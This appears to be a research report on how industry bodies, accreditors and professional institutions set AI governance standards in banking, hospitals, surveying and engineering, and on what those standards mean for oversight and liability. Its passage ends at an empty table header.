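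Some compliance writers already use the framework as a point of comparison. For instance, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*, from stayblog's newsletter, compares states' AI rules by how well they align with NIST's framework and the Cyber Risk Institute's. Internal auditors are perhaps the most likely to hold banks to the Cyber Risk Institute's framework. They need criteria for examining a chatbot, and the April guidance contains none, whereas external auditors already have COSO's framework for a bank's accounts.

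The best reason to expect regulators to accept the framework is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2018 financial trade groups published a profile, a list of security practices that a bank could use to assess itself, and the Cyber Risk Institute later took it over. Federal examiners had their own self-assessment tool for banks until August 2025, when they withdrew it and directed banks to government resources. They also named the institute's profile among the industry resources that banks could consider, without endorsing any of them. A bank that uses the profile can still expect examiners to know it.

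Nothing comparable has happened with AI so far. The Treasury's announcement publicized the new framework, but the Treasury does not examine banks. The OCC, an independent bureau within the Treasury, has written its own text.

### Should banks write the text?

The banks' case starts with expertise, since their staff run these systems every day and see how they fail, while regulators have signalled that they cannot keep up. The industry's framework is also far more usable than a footnote. A community bank with no AI specialist can answer the questionnaire, find the objectives for its stage and copy an example of evidence. Without the framework, each bank would have to write its own list of objectives, and small banks would probably do it badly or pay a consultant.

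The argument that everyone benefits from one vocabulary is less persuasive now than it was in February. The OCC has since written its own lexicon, which uses "super intelligence" for AI, and state examiners have their own risk tiers. A state-supervised bank that also follows the industry's framework may have to classify the same chatbot under two schemes.

The main objection is that the supervised firms wrote the objectives they are tested against. More than a hundred banks are unlikely to agree on an objective that most of them would fail or that would make a profitable product unworkable, so the objectives may describe what large banks already do. Letting each bank set its own limits makes this worse, because an industry group cannot require all banks to correct wrong advice about stolen cards, as a regulator could.

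Public criticism has so far targeted the regulators more than the framework. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She fears the policies could obstruct needed oversight of AI-enabled risks.

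One of the new limits applies to matters requiring attention, the criticisms that once gave SR 11-7 its force. According to the August 2026 *FinReg Focus*, a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, examiners may now issue one only for an actual violation of banking law or for imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. They do not have to show that the harm is likely, as they would for an unsafe or unsound practice. A chatbot that costs some customers $450 each could hardly be expected to do material harm to the finances of a bank with billions in assets, so an examiner who wanted to criticise it would probably have to show that the bank had broken a law, for instance by misleading its customers.

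Others think examiners already have enough power. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in an American Banker opinion article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, wants lighter oversight for low-risk uses.

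Examiners have not adopted the industry framework's 230 objectives as their own questions, which weakens the objection about drafting. State supervisors and the OCC have both published their own questions, and banks that use the framework mainly to prepare for them are probably better organised than they would be without it. The more serious problem is that a bank can meet the objectives with loose limits, and federal examiners have less power to object than they had in 2011. Better drafting would not fix this, because the problem depends on what examiners are allowed to do when they find a weak control.

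### Singapore's division of labour

In Singapore, by contrast, the financial regulator worked with industry to study the risks of generative AI in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank, began Project MindForge in 2023 with a group of banks and technology companies. The first phase sorted the risks into seven areas, including fairness, accountability, and data security. The project then grew to include insurers and other financial firms, which worked on a handbook about managing AI risk in practice.

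Singapore's authority sets the expectations itself rather than leaving them to the project, and firms help write the guidance on how to meet them. In November 2025 the authority published proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions and asked for comments. The guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents, which the American agencies left out five months later.

A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but the authority can consider how well the firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. The American agencies, by contrast, promised in April not to criticise firms for non-compliance with their own guidance. A Singaporean bank with a poorly monitored chatbot would therefore have more reason to worry about its regulator than an American bank with the same chatbot, although neither would have broken a binding rule on AI.

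The arrangement suits a small country with one financial regulator. In the United States, three federal agencies and the states would have to agree on the expectations first. A regulator that worked on a handbook with banks may also find it awkward to criticise a bank that followed it.

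## How did a hospital accreditor and a coalition come to define responsible AI in medicine?

The Joint Commission, a private accreditor, regularly inspects most American hospitals, and its approval qualifies them for Medicare payments. Its AI guidance is voluntary, but hospital managers have to bear in mind that the Commission also decides what hospital inspectors look for.

### How a private inspection came to decide payment

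The American College of Surgeons began inspecting hospitals in 1918, using a one-page list of minimum standards. In 1951 it founded the Joint Commission with other associations of doctors and hospitals, which took over the inspections. Accreditation was mainly a mark of quality until 1965, when Congress created Medicare and let accreditation by the Joint Commission count as meeting most of the conditions for payment.

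Congress ended this special status in 2008. Like its smaller rivals, the Joint Commission now needs approval from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and a hospital can choose a state inspection instead. Leaving the Joint Commission is still inconvenient, because private insurers often want accreditation. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a January 2026 article by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen in the medical journal JAMA, describes the Joint Commission's accreditation requirements as a precondition for billing public and private insurers.

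The Joint Commission can require more than Medicare does, and it sometimes turns advice into a requirement. In 1998 the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons began urging its members to sign the surgical site on the patient's body before operating, because surgeons occasionally operated on the wrong knee or hip. The Joint Commission warned hospitals about the problem that year and again in 2001. Since July 2004, with no legislature involved, it has required accredited hospitals to mark the site, check the patient's identity and the planned procedure, and pause for a final check before the first incision.

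An AI requirement could arrive the same way, but in 2025 the Joint Commission announced that it would drop more than 700 requirements from its hospital programme, many of which went beyond Medicare's conditions.

### From partnership to certificate

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) started in 2021 and became a non-profit in March 2024. Its members included health systems, technology companies, start-ups and patient groups. When CHAI announced its partnership with the Joint Commission on 11 June 2025, the Joint Commission expected to bring AI guidance to more than 80 per cent of American healthcare organisations and already planned a certificate. The partnership combined the drafting experience of CHAI's members with the Joint Commission's access to hospitals.

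The accreditor and the coalition published their guidance on 17 September 2025. It has seven elements: policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. CHAI (2025) called it a first instalment that hospitals could interpret flexibly.

The playbooks followed on 27 May 2026. According to CHAI (2026), more than 150 health AI leaders took part in the workshops and workgroups that produced them. The playbooks are free to read and cover eight subjects, including some that the guidance had treated only briefly, such as managing suppliers and following a tool from purchase to retirement. CHAI expects companies that sell AI governance software to match their products to the playbooks' controls. If they do, a hospital that buys the software will also adopt much of CHAI's text.

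The Joint Commission opened its certification scheme on 1 June 2026 after consulting more than 20 coalitions and groups, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review had predicted that the 2025 guidance would probably influence later certification and accreditation. They were right about certification. On accreditation, Palmieri and colleagues noted five months before the launch that the Joint Commission had "not (yet)" added the guidance to its requirements, and the new certificate is voluntary.

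### What the guidance leaves to the hospital

Suppose a 60-bed rural hospital buys an AI tool from the company that supplies its electronic patient records. The tool warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table shows how the Joint Commission and CHAI word their advice on four subjects, and what the hospital would still have to decide for itself.

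| Subject | Wording | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Tools should be "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data" | How many patients to test, and how many missed cases are too many |
| Monitoring | Staff should check clinical tools "more often" and administrative ones "periodically" | How often, and which result would make it switch the tool off |
| Event reporting | Hospitals should send anonymised details to an outside body "where appropriate" | Which events count, and whether anyone outside learns of them |
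| Patient notice | Hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant" | Whether a patient ever hears about the tool |

Local validation means testing a tool on the organisation's own data before relying on it. Wong and colleagues showed why this matters in 2021, when they tested a sepsis warning tool from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The tool missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all patients. It was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it than Epic had reported. Epic has since revised the tool.

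Under the guidance, the rural hospital should ask the supplier how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will adjust the tool or test it on patients like the hospital's own. Palmieri and colleagues list validation on local patient data before deployment among the core recommendations. The guidance's own wording is looser, because the hospital may do this work through its supplier, and the advice on evaluating bias and using representative data applies only "when possible."

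Monitoring continues after the tool goes into use. A manager first considers how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it worked badly. A sepsis alarm affects treatment within hours, so staff should check it more often than appointment-scheduling software. They might compare alarms with patients' records every three months and whenever the supplier updates the tool. The drafters suggest specifying in the purchase contract who does this work.

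If an update makes the sepsis alarm miss patients, staff should record the failure in the hospital's incident system, as they would a medication error. The hospital can also report it in confidence to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports and looks for patterns. The drafters made reporting voluntary to avoid a regulatory burden that might slow innovation. As a result, nobody can calculate how often these alarms fail, since a hospital that reports nothing may have had no failures or may have chosen not to report them. Federal law also keeps most information prepared for these organisations out of lawsuits, which encourages hospitals to be frank but leaves an injured patient's lawyer with less evidence.

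Palmieri and colleagues find the advice on telling patients surprisingly strict, but think the words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave the hard questions unanswered. Doctors do not ask for consent to use one scalpel rather than another, and it is unclear whether a radiologist would need a disclaimer on every report. Legislators can answer such questions more precisely. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities and practices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional read and reviewed it first.

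The guidance uses firmer language about data security, where federal privacy law already binds hospitals. It states that data protections should "at least include" encryption, strict access controls, regular security assessments and a plan for responding to breaches. Vague phrases are more common in the parts about AI itself, where hospitals had less law to guide them.

### What a reviewer examines

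The certification standards cover five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training. Safety event reporting was a separate element of the 2025 guidance but no longer has its own heading, though a reviewer could still ask about it under monitoring. Organisations may have to show, for example, written policies on which uses of AI they permit and prohibit, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

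Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July 2026 that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer used "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections, and picked one AI tool from the network's inventory. Staff then had to produce the supplier's contract, the data they used to evaluate the tool, their process for introducing it and their assessment of its risks.

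The reviewer also asked staff whether they followed the tool without question, ignored it or even knew it existed. An emergency nurse said that staff there treated its output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count. Interviews like these can reveal problems that documents don't show, such as an alarm that nurses have learned to silence.

The Joint Commission does not test the AI tools a hospital uses, so its certificate, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is weak evidence that any one tool is accurate. The law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) adds that the certificate does not cover appropriate uses either, so it does not settle whether a hospital should use AI for a particular decision. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) fairly describes the certificate as a sign that it has safeguards and monitoring in place, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the network's AI tools are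 accurate.

The Joint Commission made the scheme less demanding during development. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that the designers first considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee. They dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler and take blood samples. He gave the example of an Oklahoma clinic that buys an AI ultrasound machine and could hardly find seven specialists to vet it. Hospitals also decide which tools the rules cover. When asked about AI in the laundry's washing machines, Walders thought a hospital could leave those out.

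Hospitals set their own limits, which makes the certificate easier for small hospitals to earn. It also makes the certificate harder for outsiders to interpret, because one certified hospital may have set far stricter limits than another.

### Why small hospitals struggle

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) examined how often hospitals already did these checks, using a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used AI or other predictive models, and most of those had a model from their records supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own data, but only 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have done these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models.

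The hospitals reported on themselves, and nobody verified whether a "check" meant a careful study or a quick look at a few records. The survey also came two years before the joint guidance, so it cannot show whether the guidance changed anything.

Money explains part of the difference between hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they expect these hospitals to buy standard products and trust their suppliers. Overseeing AI is expensive even for rich hospitals. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, has described one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

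Small hospitals also have too few patients to check reliably for bias. If the rural hospital treats 100 people with sepsis in a year and the alarm catches 80, the alarm's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent, which is rough but useful. To check for bias, the hospital has to split those 100 people into groups. If ten of them are Native American and the alarm catches six, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent, so the hospital would learn almost nothing, however skilled its statisticians.

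Local validation at a hospital like this can catch only gross failures, such as an alarm that hardly ever goes off. Finer checks need data pooled from many hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues ask why thousands of organisations should each do this work when one competent body could do it for all of them. They point out that a hospital can rely on a doctor's state licence instead of examining the doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI tools in that way.

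### The dispute over the coalition

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs", independent laboratories that would test health AI tools before hospitals used them. The Biden administration liked the idea because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lacked the staff to test all these tools itself. Two senior federal health officials joined CHAI's board as non-voting members, but left in July 2024 after Republican members of Congress criticised the FDA's involvement. The lawmakers objected that small businesses had no guaranteed place in the coalition's governance.

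The Trump administration turned against CHAI in October 2025. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, argued that large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors. They said the government should not hand a regulator's work to a private group it could not hold accountable. Gizmodo, quoting Politico, reports that O'Neill objected to developers having to "submit their work for the analysis of their competitors". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, warned on social media of a "regulatory cartel".

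Anderson replied to members that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. In response to the point about competition, he said that CHAI's 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller healthcare providers, KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) reports.

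By then CHAI had already dropped the labs. Anderson later said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* that the plan had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, because hospitals wanted help monitoring tools after buying them more than help testing them beforehand. But he had not made this clear in public, and Becker's still credited CHAI with two labs in October 2025. The officials' attack on the plan was understandable, since Anderson had told members that June that "the assurance labs are not dead".

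O'Neill and Makary's argument about competition was reasonable, since a start-up would have good cause to worry if a rival helped design the test its product had to pass. But they went too far in writing that the previous administration had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. Although that administration had promoted the labs and its officials had sat on CHAI's board, developers did not need CHAI's permission to sell a product.

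The officials mostly did not criticize the Joint Commission guidance. They wrote that they welcomed groups "offering suggestions for best practices", and O'Neill later repeated that companies had a right to "team up with each other", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O'Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*. He complained that people might mistake CHAI for the regulator or think they had to go through it to reach the government.

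If the guidance became part of accreditation, some hospitals' payments could depend on a text that CHAI had helped to write. CMS, which approves the Joint Commission's hospital programme and reviews changes to it, is part of the health department where O'Neill and Makary worked when they wrote. Officials who share their view could probably delay or block such a requirement.

CHAI lost Microsoft and Amazon after the dispute, though Anderson says no hospital or other care provider left. It then published the playbooks and, in July 2026, started a programme to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, as PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports. Early in 2026 it also told partner companies that sell governance services to stop calling themselves certified by CHAI.

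No national body has taken up the work that the labs were meant to do. The American Heart Association is developing a smaller laboratory for tools that predict heart disease and related conditions. In June 2026 federal health officials reported that the healthcare sector wanted the government's help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Anderson has since turned to the states, some of which run "sandboxes" where new products can be tried under supervision. He argues that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

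### How radiologists share the testing

The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for American radiologists, has partly addressed the problem of small numbers. In 2024 it began recognising radiology departments and imaging centres that govern AI well. Many of its requirements resemble those for the Joint Commission's certificate, including a governance group, an inventory of tools and staff training. The college also runs a registry called Assess-AI, to which departments send the results of their AI tools along with the radiologists' own reports.

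Suppose 200 departments use the same software to spot bleeding in the brain on scans. A small department that sees three such cases a month could not tell on its own whether the software was getting worse. With the registry, it can compare its results with those of other departments, and someone may notice a fault that appears only on one manufacturer's scanners.

One weakness of the comparison is that it treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer. A radiologist who has seen the software's result may be inclined to agree with it, and both can miss the same bleed. Radiology is also unusually well suited to such a registry, since nearly every scan produces a written report soon afterwards. A hospital checking a sepsis prediction tool has to work out from the records which patients had sepsis, and doctors disagree about how to define it.

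The college has seen a voluntary scheme become compulsory before. It began offering accreditation to mammography facilities in 1987. In 1992 Congress required every mammography facility to be accredited by an approved body, and the FDA approved the college as one. Nobody has proposed the same for AI in radiology, but legislators who wanted to require accreditation could use the existing scheme.

### Does the hospital or the doctor answer for a mistake?

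Palmieri and colleagues think the joint guidance will plausibly affect liability even without being part of accreditation, and they expect it to be especially useful to doctors. If a sepsis alarm fails and the patient sues, the doctor can point out that the guidance makes the hospital responsible for choosing, testing and monitoring the tool. A hospital that could not afford to follow the guidance is then in a difficult position, though the scholars add that a court may take the hospital's resources into account.

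No court appears to have ruled on this yet, but an old case involving the Joint Commission supports the scholars' reasoning. In 1960 Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old student in Illinois, broke his leg playing football. A doctor at the local hospital put on a cast that was too tight, and the nurses did not act in time on the signs that blood was no longer reaching the foot. Darling lost the lower part of the leg. The doctor settled, and the hospital argued that it was not responsible for medical decisions.

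In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital and ruled that the jury could consider the Joint Commission's accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what a hospital ought to do. The judges held that the standards did not settle the question but did show that the profession thought it feasible for hospitals to take responsibility for patients' care. Many American doctors are not employees of the hospitals where they work, so a hospital is often liable for a doctor's mistake only if the hospital itself was negligent. The AI guidance could help a patient's lawyer prove that negligence.

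Darling's lawyers could use standards that hospitals had to meet to keep their accreditation, but a hospital sued over AI can argue that the joint guidance is voluntary and that its drafters left most decisions to hospitals. That argument is weaker if the hospital holds the certificate, because the hospital has told the public that it follows the approach.

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, makes doctors responsible for how they use AI and respond to its recommendations. Doctors should be able to give reasons for following a recommendation and should record their reasons for departing from one. The policy is advice to the state boards, which license and discipline doctors and can adopt, change or ignore it. A board that adopts it can use it in disciplinary cases,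 where a doctor may lose the right to practise.

In October 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, published its own framework for AI agents in healthcare. Industry groups have been writing such guidance in the absence of federal rules, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026).

A doctor could follow the federation's policy and still harm a patient by using a tool nobody had tested. In the rural hospital, a doctor who ignored a sepsis alarm without recording why might have to answer to the state board. If the alarm never sounded, the doctor had no recommendation to accept or reject, and the patient's lawyer would instead ask the hospital how it had tested the tool.

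## What do engineers' and surveyors' bodies require, and what happens in a dispute?

Chartered surveyors who use AI in work for clients must follow the AI standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whereas an American hospital can ignore the Joint Commission's AI guidance without losing its accreditation. The RICS standard took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies in every country. It covers about 150,000 surveyors, according to *The RICS sets global standards on the use of AI* by Artefact, the consultancy that employs one of the drafting group's two chairs. Members don't have to use AI (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, in RICS's construction journal), but those who do must document a good deal.

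### What a surveyor has to record

RICS members may depart from a "should" if they do something equally good, but Pullinger and Rowlands wrote almost every instruction in the AI standard as a "must". Firms still have flexibility because they make most decisions about AI themselves, though they have to record them.

The duties apply only when an AI output has a "material impact" on the surveying service, which depends on whether and how the output can influence that service. Summarising documents that the surveyor relies on for a report would count, as would drafting a significant part of an opinion or recommending which part of a building to investigate. Booking meeting rooms would not count, but an assistant that writes emails to clients may, according to RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, a web page that answers members' questions.

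Members who commented on the draft wanted a tighter definition of material impact. According to RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the drafting group added an explanation but accepted that a regulator needs some vagueness. If a firm and RICS disagree about a particular use, RICS's Regulatory Tribunal decides. A firm must record a finding of material impact and its reasons, but need not record a finding of no material impact. This saves small firms some work, but a firm that wrongly finds no material impact may have no record of its reasons.

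A firm whose AI use has a material impact has to keep:

- a written assessment of whether AI is the most appropriate tool, which considers the alternatives, data risks, likely errors and bias, and any available information on environmental impact;
- a register of its AI systems, with the purpose of each, the date of first use and the date of the next review;
- a risk register, which staff review at least quarterly, giving each risk's likelihood, its impact, the plan for managing it and how much of it the firm accepts;
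- a file on each supplier, with the firm's written questions about training data, legal compliance and liability, among other things, and the answers.

If a supplier refuses to answer, the firm can still buy the tool, provided it identifies the risks of not knowing and adds them to the register. RICS also requires a record of how far anyone has tested the tool in practice, but does not set a minimum amount of testing.

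Once the tool is in use, a qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision on whether its output is reliable, and accept responsibility for using that output. The decision must state any assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, and whether anything could reduce those concerns. It must conclude whether the output can reasonably be used for its purpose. If it can't, the firm must tell the client in writing. One suggestion in the consultation was that a clear disclaimer should be enough. The drafting group called this "wholly inappropriate" because every client should get a surveyor's judgement.

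Firms that automate outputs or produce them in large numbers generally do not have to write a decision on each one. They must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output, including those nobody checked. RICS lets firms choose the sample size and interval.

Firms must tell clients in writing, before using AI, when they will use it and for what purpose. The terms of engagement must also explain how a client can contest the use of AI, seek redress or opt out, "if at all". They must state the extent of the firm's professional indemnity cover for AI if that information is available. RICS tells members that its minimum insurance wording does not exclude AI used in normal business, so most firms should be able to confirm cover. A firm that develops and sells AI tools should ask its insurer to extend the policy.

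Many of the 71 people and organisations that took part in the consultation were unsure about the workload. Only 61 per cent of those who answered thought the expectations were realistic, and the most common estimate of the time needed to comply was three to six months. The drafters rejected a proposal for outside audits as too costly. They described record keeping as "a tool for consistency and responsible use, rather than for auditing purposes", but a lawyer suing a firm can still use the records as evidence.

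### A missed defect

Suppose a firm surveys a house for a buyer, who then pays £400,000 for it. An AI tool marks possible cracks and damp in the surveyor's photographs and suggests which areas to examine. The photographs of the roof space are dark, and the tool marks nothing in them. The surveyor spends most of the visit on a damp wall that the tool marked, and reports that the roof timbers are sound. Six months later a builder finds rot in the rafters. The house was worth only £370,000 in that condition, so the buyer sues for the £30,000 difference, which is how English courts usually measure the loss from a careless survey.

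The AI standard applies because the tool recommended where to look. The judge will ask whether a reasonably competent surveyor would have found the rot, and will hear expert surveyors on that question. Pullinger and Rowlands state that it is likely that "a judge, adjudicator or equivalent will take RICS professional standards into account". That sentence, from the document's general definitions, is a prediction about all RICS standards, not a rule of law. Lawyers who advise the industry predict the same for the AI standard. CMS expects it to provide "clear benchmarks" for surveyors' conduct, and McArdle and Benz (2025), in *RICS sets the standard*, write that negligence claims "could increasingly hinge" on whether a firm complied.

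The buyer can get some of the firm's records before suing. RICS's *Client information note* explains that, under the standard, clients may ask for written information about the type of AI system, the checks the firm made before using it, how the firm manages its risks, and the decisions about reliability. Her lawyers could normally obtain the other relevant records during the case.

| Record | How the buyer might use it | How the firm might use it |
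|---|---|---|
| Risk register | The firm listed poor light as a cause of missed defects, but did nothing about it | The firm told surveyors to examine dark areas in person |
| Supplier file | Nobody had tried the tool on roof spaces | The firm tried the tool on houses with known defects and recorded the results |
| Reliability decision | The same paragraph appears in 300 other reports | The surveyor noted the dark photographs and described what an inspection by torch showed |
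| Random samples | The samples were too small to reveal much | Regular checks found few missed defects |
| Terms of engagement | The buyer did not know that AI would help decide where to look | The buyer agreed to this in writing |

The reliability decision would probably matter most. Suppose the surveyor wrote that the roof photographs were too dark to rely on, that a torch inspection found no rot, and that insulation hid the lower ends of the rafters. The dispute would be about whether a competent surveyor would have lifted the insulation, which has little to do with AI. If the decision is a stock paragraph that does not mention the roof, the buyer can argue that the surveyor let the tool decide where to look. The firm would struggle to claim that the weakness was unknown, because RICS's own case study on defect detection warns that poor lighting and hidden views can distort a tool's results.

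A year of random samples with no missed defects would be weak evidence that the firm's tool worked if a reviewer checked only 20 photographs a month. Suppose the tool misses a defect in one photograph in 200. The chance that a month's sample contains no missed defect is then about 90 per cent (0.995²⁰), and the reviewer would have to check about 600 photographs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The buyer could also argue that surveying one house for one client is not high-volume work, so the surveyor should have written a full decision.

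Missing records alone would not win the buyer's case. If the firm skipped a quarterly review of its risk register, RICS could discipline it even if no client had lost money, but the buyer would still have to prove that a competent surveyor would have found the rot. Failing to record a reliability decision is more dangerous for the firm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has suggested that judges might view the evidence in the claimant's favour where a professional ought to have recorded such a decision, and RICS now requires surveyors to do so. Even with good records, a judge could still find the firm negligent if the rafters were visibly sagging.

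### Has anyone used the standard yet?

No disciplinary decision or court judgment applying the RICS standard was known by early December 2026. In *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, RICS staff Sawhney, Storey and Bagust warn members about the consequences of relying on unchecked AI. They cite a database of more than 1,300 cases, which typically involve AI-generated material, such as invented citations, submitted to a court. The example closest to surveying is a construction dispute in which an American contract appeals board struck out a party's brief. They probably did not know of a case against a surveyor, since one would have supported their warning better.

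The absence of decisions is weak evidence about whether firms comply, because disciplinary cases are slow. In July 2026 an RICS panel reprimanded and fined a member over training records for 2022 and January 2023, according to RICS's *Decision of the Disciplinary Panel* (2026). In August another panel dealt with charges that a candidate for membership had copied part of a submission in March 2023. At that pace, the first decision on AI use after March 2026 might not appear until 2029. A negligence claim can take as long because the client first has to discover the defect, and most claims settle before a judge rules.

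### What engineers' bodies ask for

The main American engineering societies ask for much less paperwork. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an environmental engineer who turned to AI tools for two jobs after losing the help of a retired mentor. The engineer thoroughly checked an AI-drafted report on a contaminant, but only glanced over AI-generated plans for groundwater works. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

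The board approved of the engineer's checks on the report but objected that the engineer had put the client's information into the tool without permission and left out technical citations. Its reasoning about confidentiality is weak in one respect, because it treated uploading data to "open-source" AI as much the same as publishing it. Some open-source software runs on a user's own computer and sends nothing elsewhere.

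The board concluded that using AI to help draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" before sealing them. American engineers seal a document by stamping it to accept professional responsibility. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement "from conception to completion", so reviewing finished drawings is not enough. This is stricter than the RICS requirement, which lets surveyors decide whether an output is reliable after the tool has produced it.

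The board was less clear about whether engineers must tell clients they used AI. In its discussion, it said the engineer should have disclosed the AI use, just as engineers credit other people's contributions, because AI had shaped the work so much. But it concluded that the engineer had no duty to disclose AI use unless the contract required it, and advised engineers only to "consider" doing so. In a dispute, both sides could therefore cite the opinion, with the engineer relying on the conclusion and the client on the discussion.

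The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that civil engineers must keep responsibility for their projects and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. It does not mention records, tests or clients. The central message of Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) is also that engineers remain responsible for the final decision.

Engineering firms have gone further and tried to stop their own guidance from becoming a benchmark. *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* (2024), written by a committee of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), opens with a notice that nothing in it establishes "any facet of a design professional's standard of care". Readers may use the text as they see fit, "including not at all". Most of the advice is about things firms "may wish" to do, such as considering whether they have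 to tell clients about AI. The guidelines are not entirely consistent, though, since one passage refers to the need to comply with "these standards of practice".

The notice may not work as well as the committee hopes. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025) explains that in a negligence claim, American courts ask what care an engineer's peers of good standing would ordinarily take. An expert could still cite the guidelines as evidence that engineering firms knew in 2024 that AI output needed human checks. But the defence could point to the wording, and it would be hard to show that a firm had fallen short of a list of suggestions.

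State boards that license engineers can take away the right to practise from those who break their rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), issued after many inquiries, concluded that existing rules were adequate. Licensees remain responsible for whatever they sign and seal, should review AI output, and should not use AI for work in which they lack competence. The board has not added any paperwork for using AI.

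Canadian regulators have moved closer to RICS's approach. In May 2026 the board of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), which licenses both professions in the province, approved the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). PEGNL describes its guidelines as what is normally expected of a "reasonable and prudent" engineer, which is close to the language of negligence law. It adds that only courts can decide liability, and that members who do not follow its guidelines could face discipline.

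The Newfoundland regulator is stricter than RICS about testing. Engineers must take reasonable steps to verify a tool. At a minimum, they must try it on problems with known answers, change the inputs to see how the results respond, and document the outcome. For the roof tool, an engineer might use photographs of rafters in which inspectors had already found rot. Nobody outside the supplier can inspect the workings of a commercial language model, so the engineer has to review its output more closely instead.

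Engineers must keep auditable records of which AI tool and version they used, what it did and how they checked it, and must tell clients when AI materially influenced the work. If someone complains, the regulator's committee will consider this evidence, and the engineer cannot blame the software.

The same list of minimum steps includes "Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001". That standard is for organisations, so it is unclear how a self-employed engineer would comply with it or why it belongs in a list of technical tests. Taken literally, the line could let a disciplinary committee hold engineers to a voluntary standard.

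Ontario's engineering regulator has adopted Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) as its own guideline, and the Newfoundland regulator lists it as a resource. Under the British Columbia text, engineers document their checks on AI tools and keep project records for at least 10 years.

| Body | Must members tell clients about AI? | Must they keep records on AI? | Can the body stop someone from practising? |
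|---|---|---|---|
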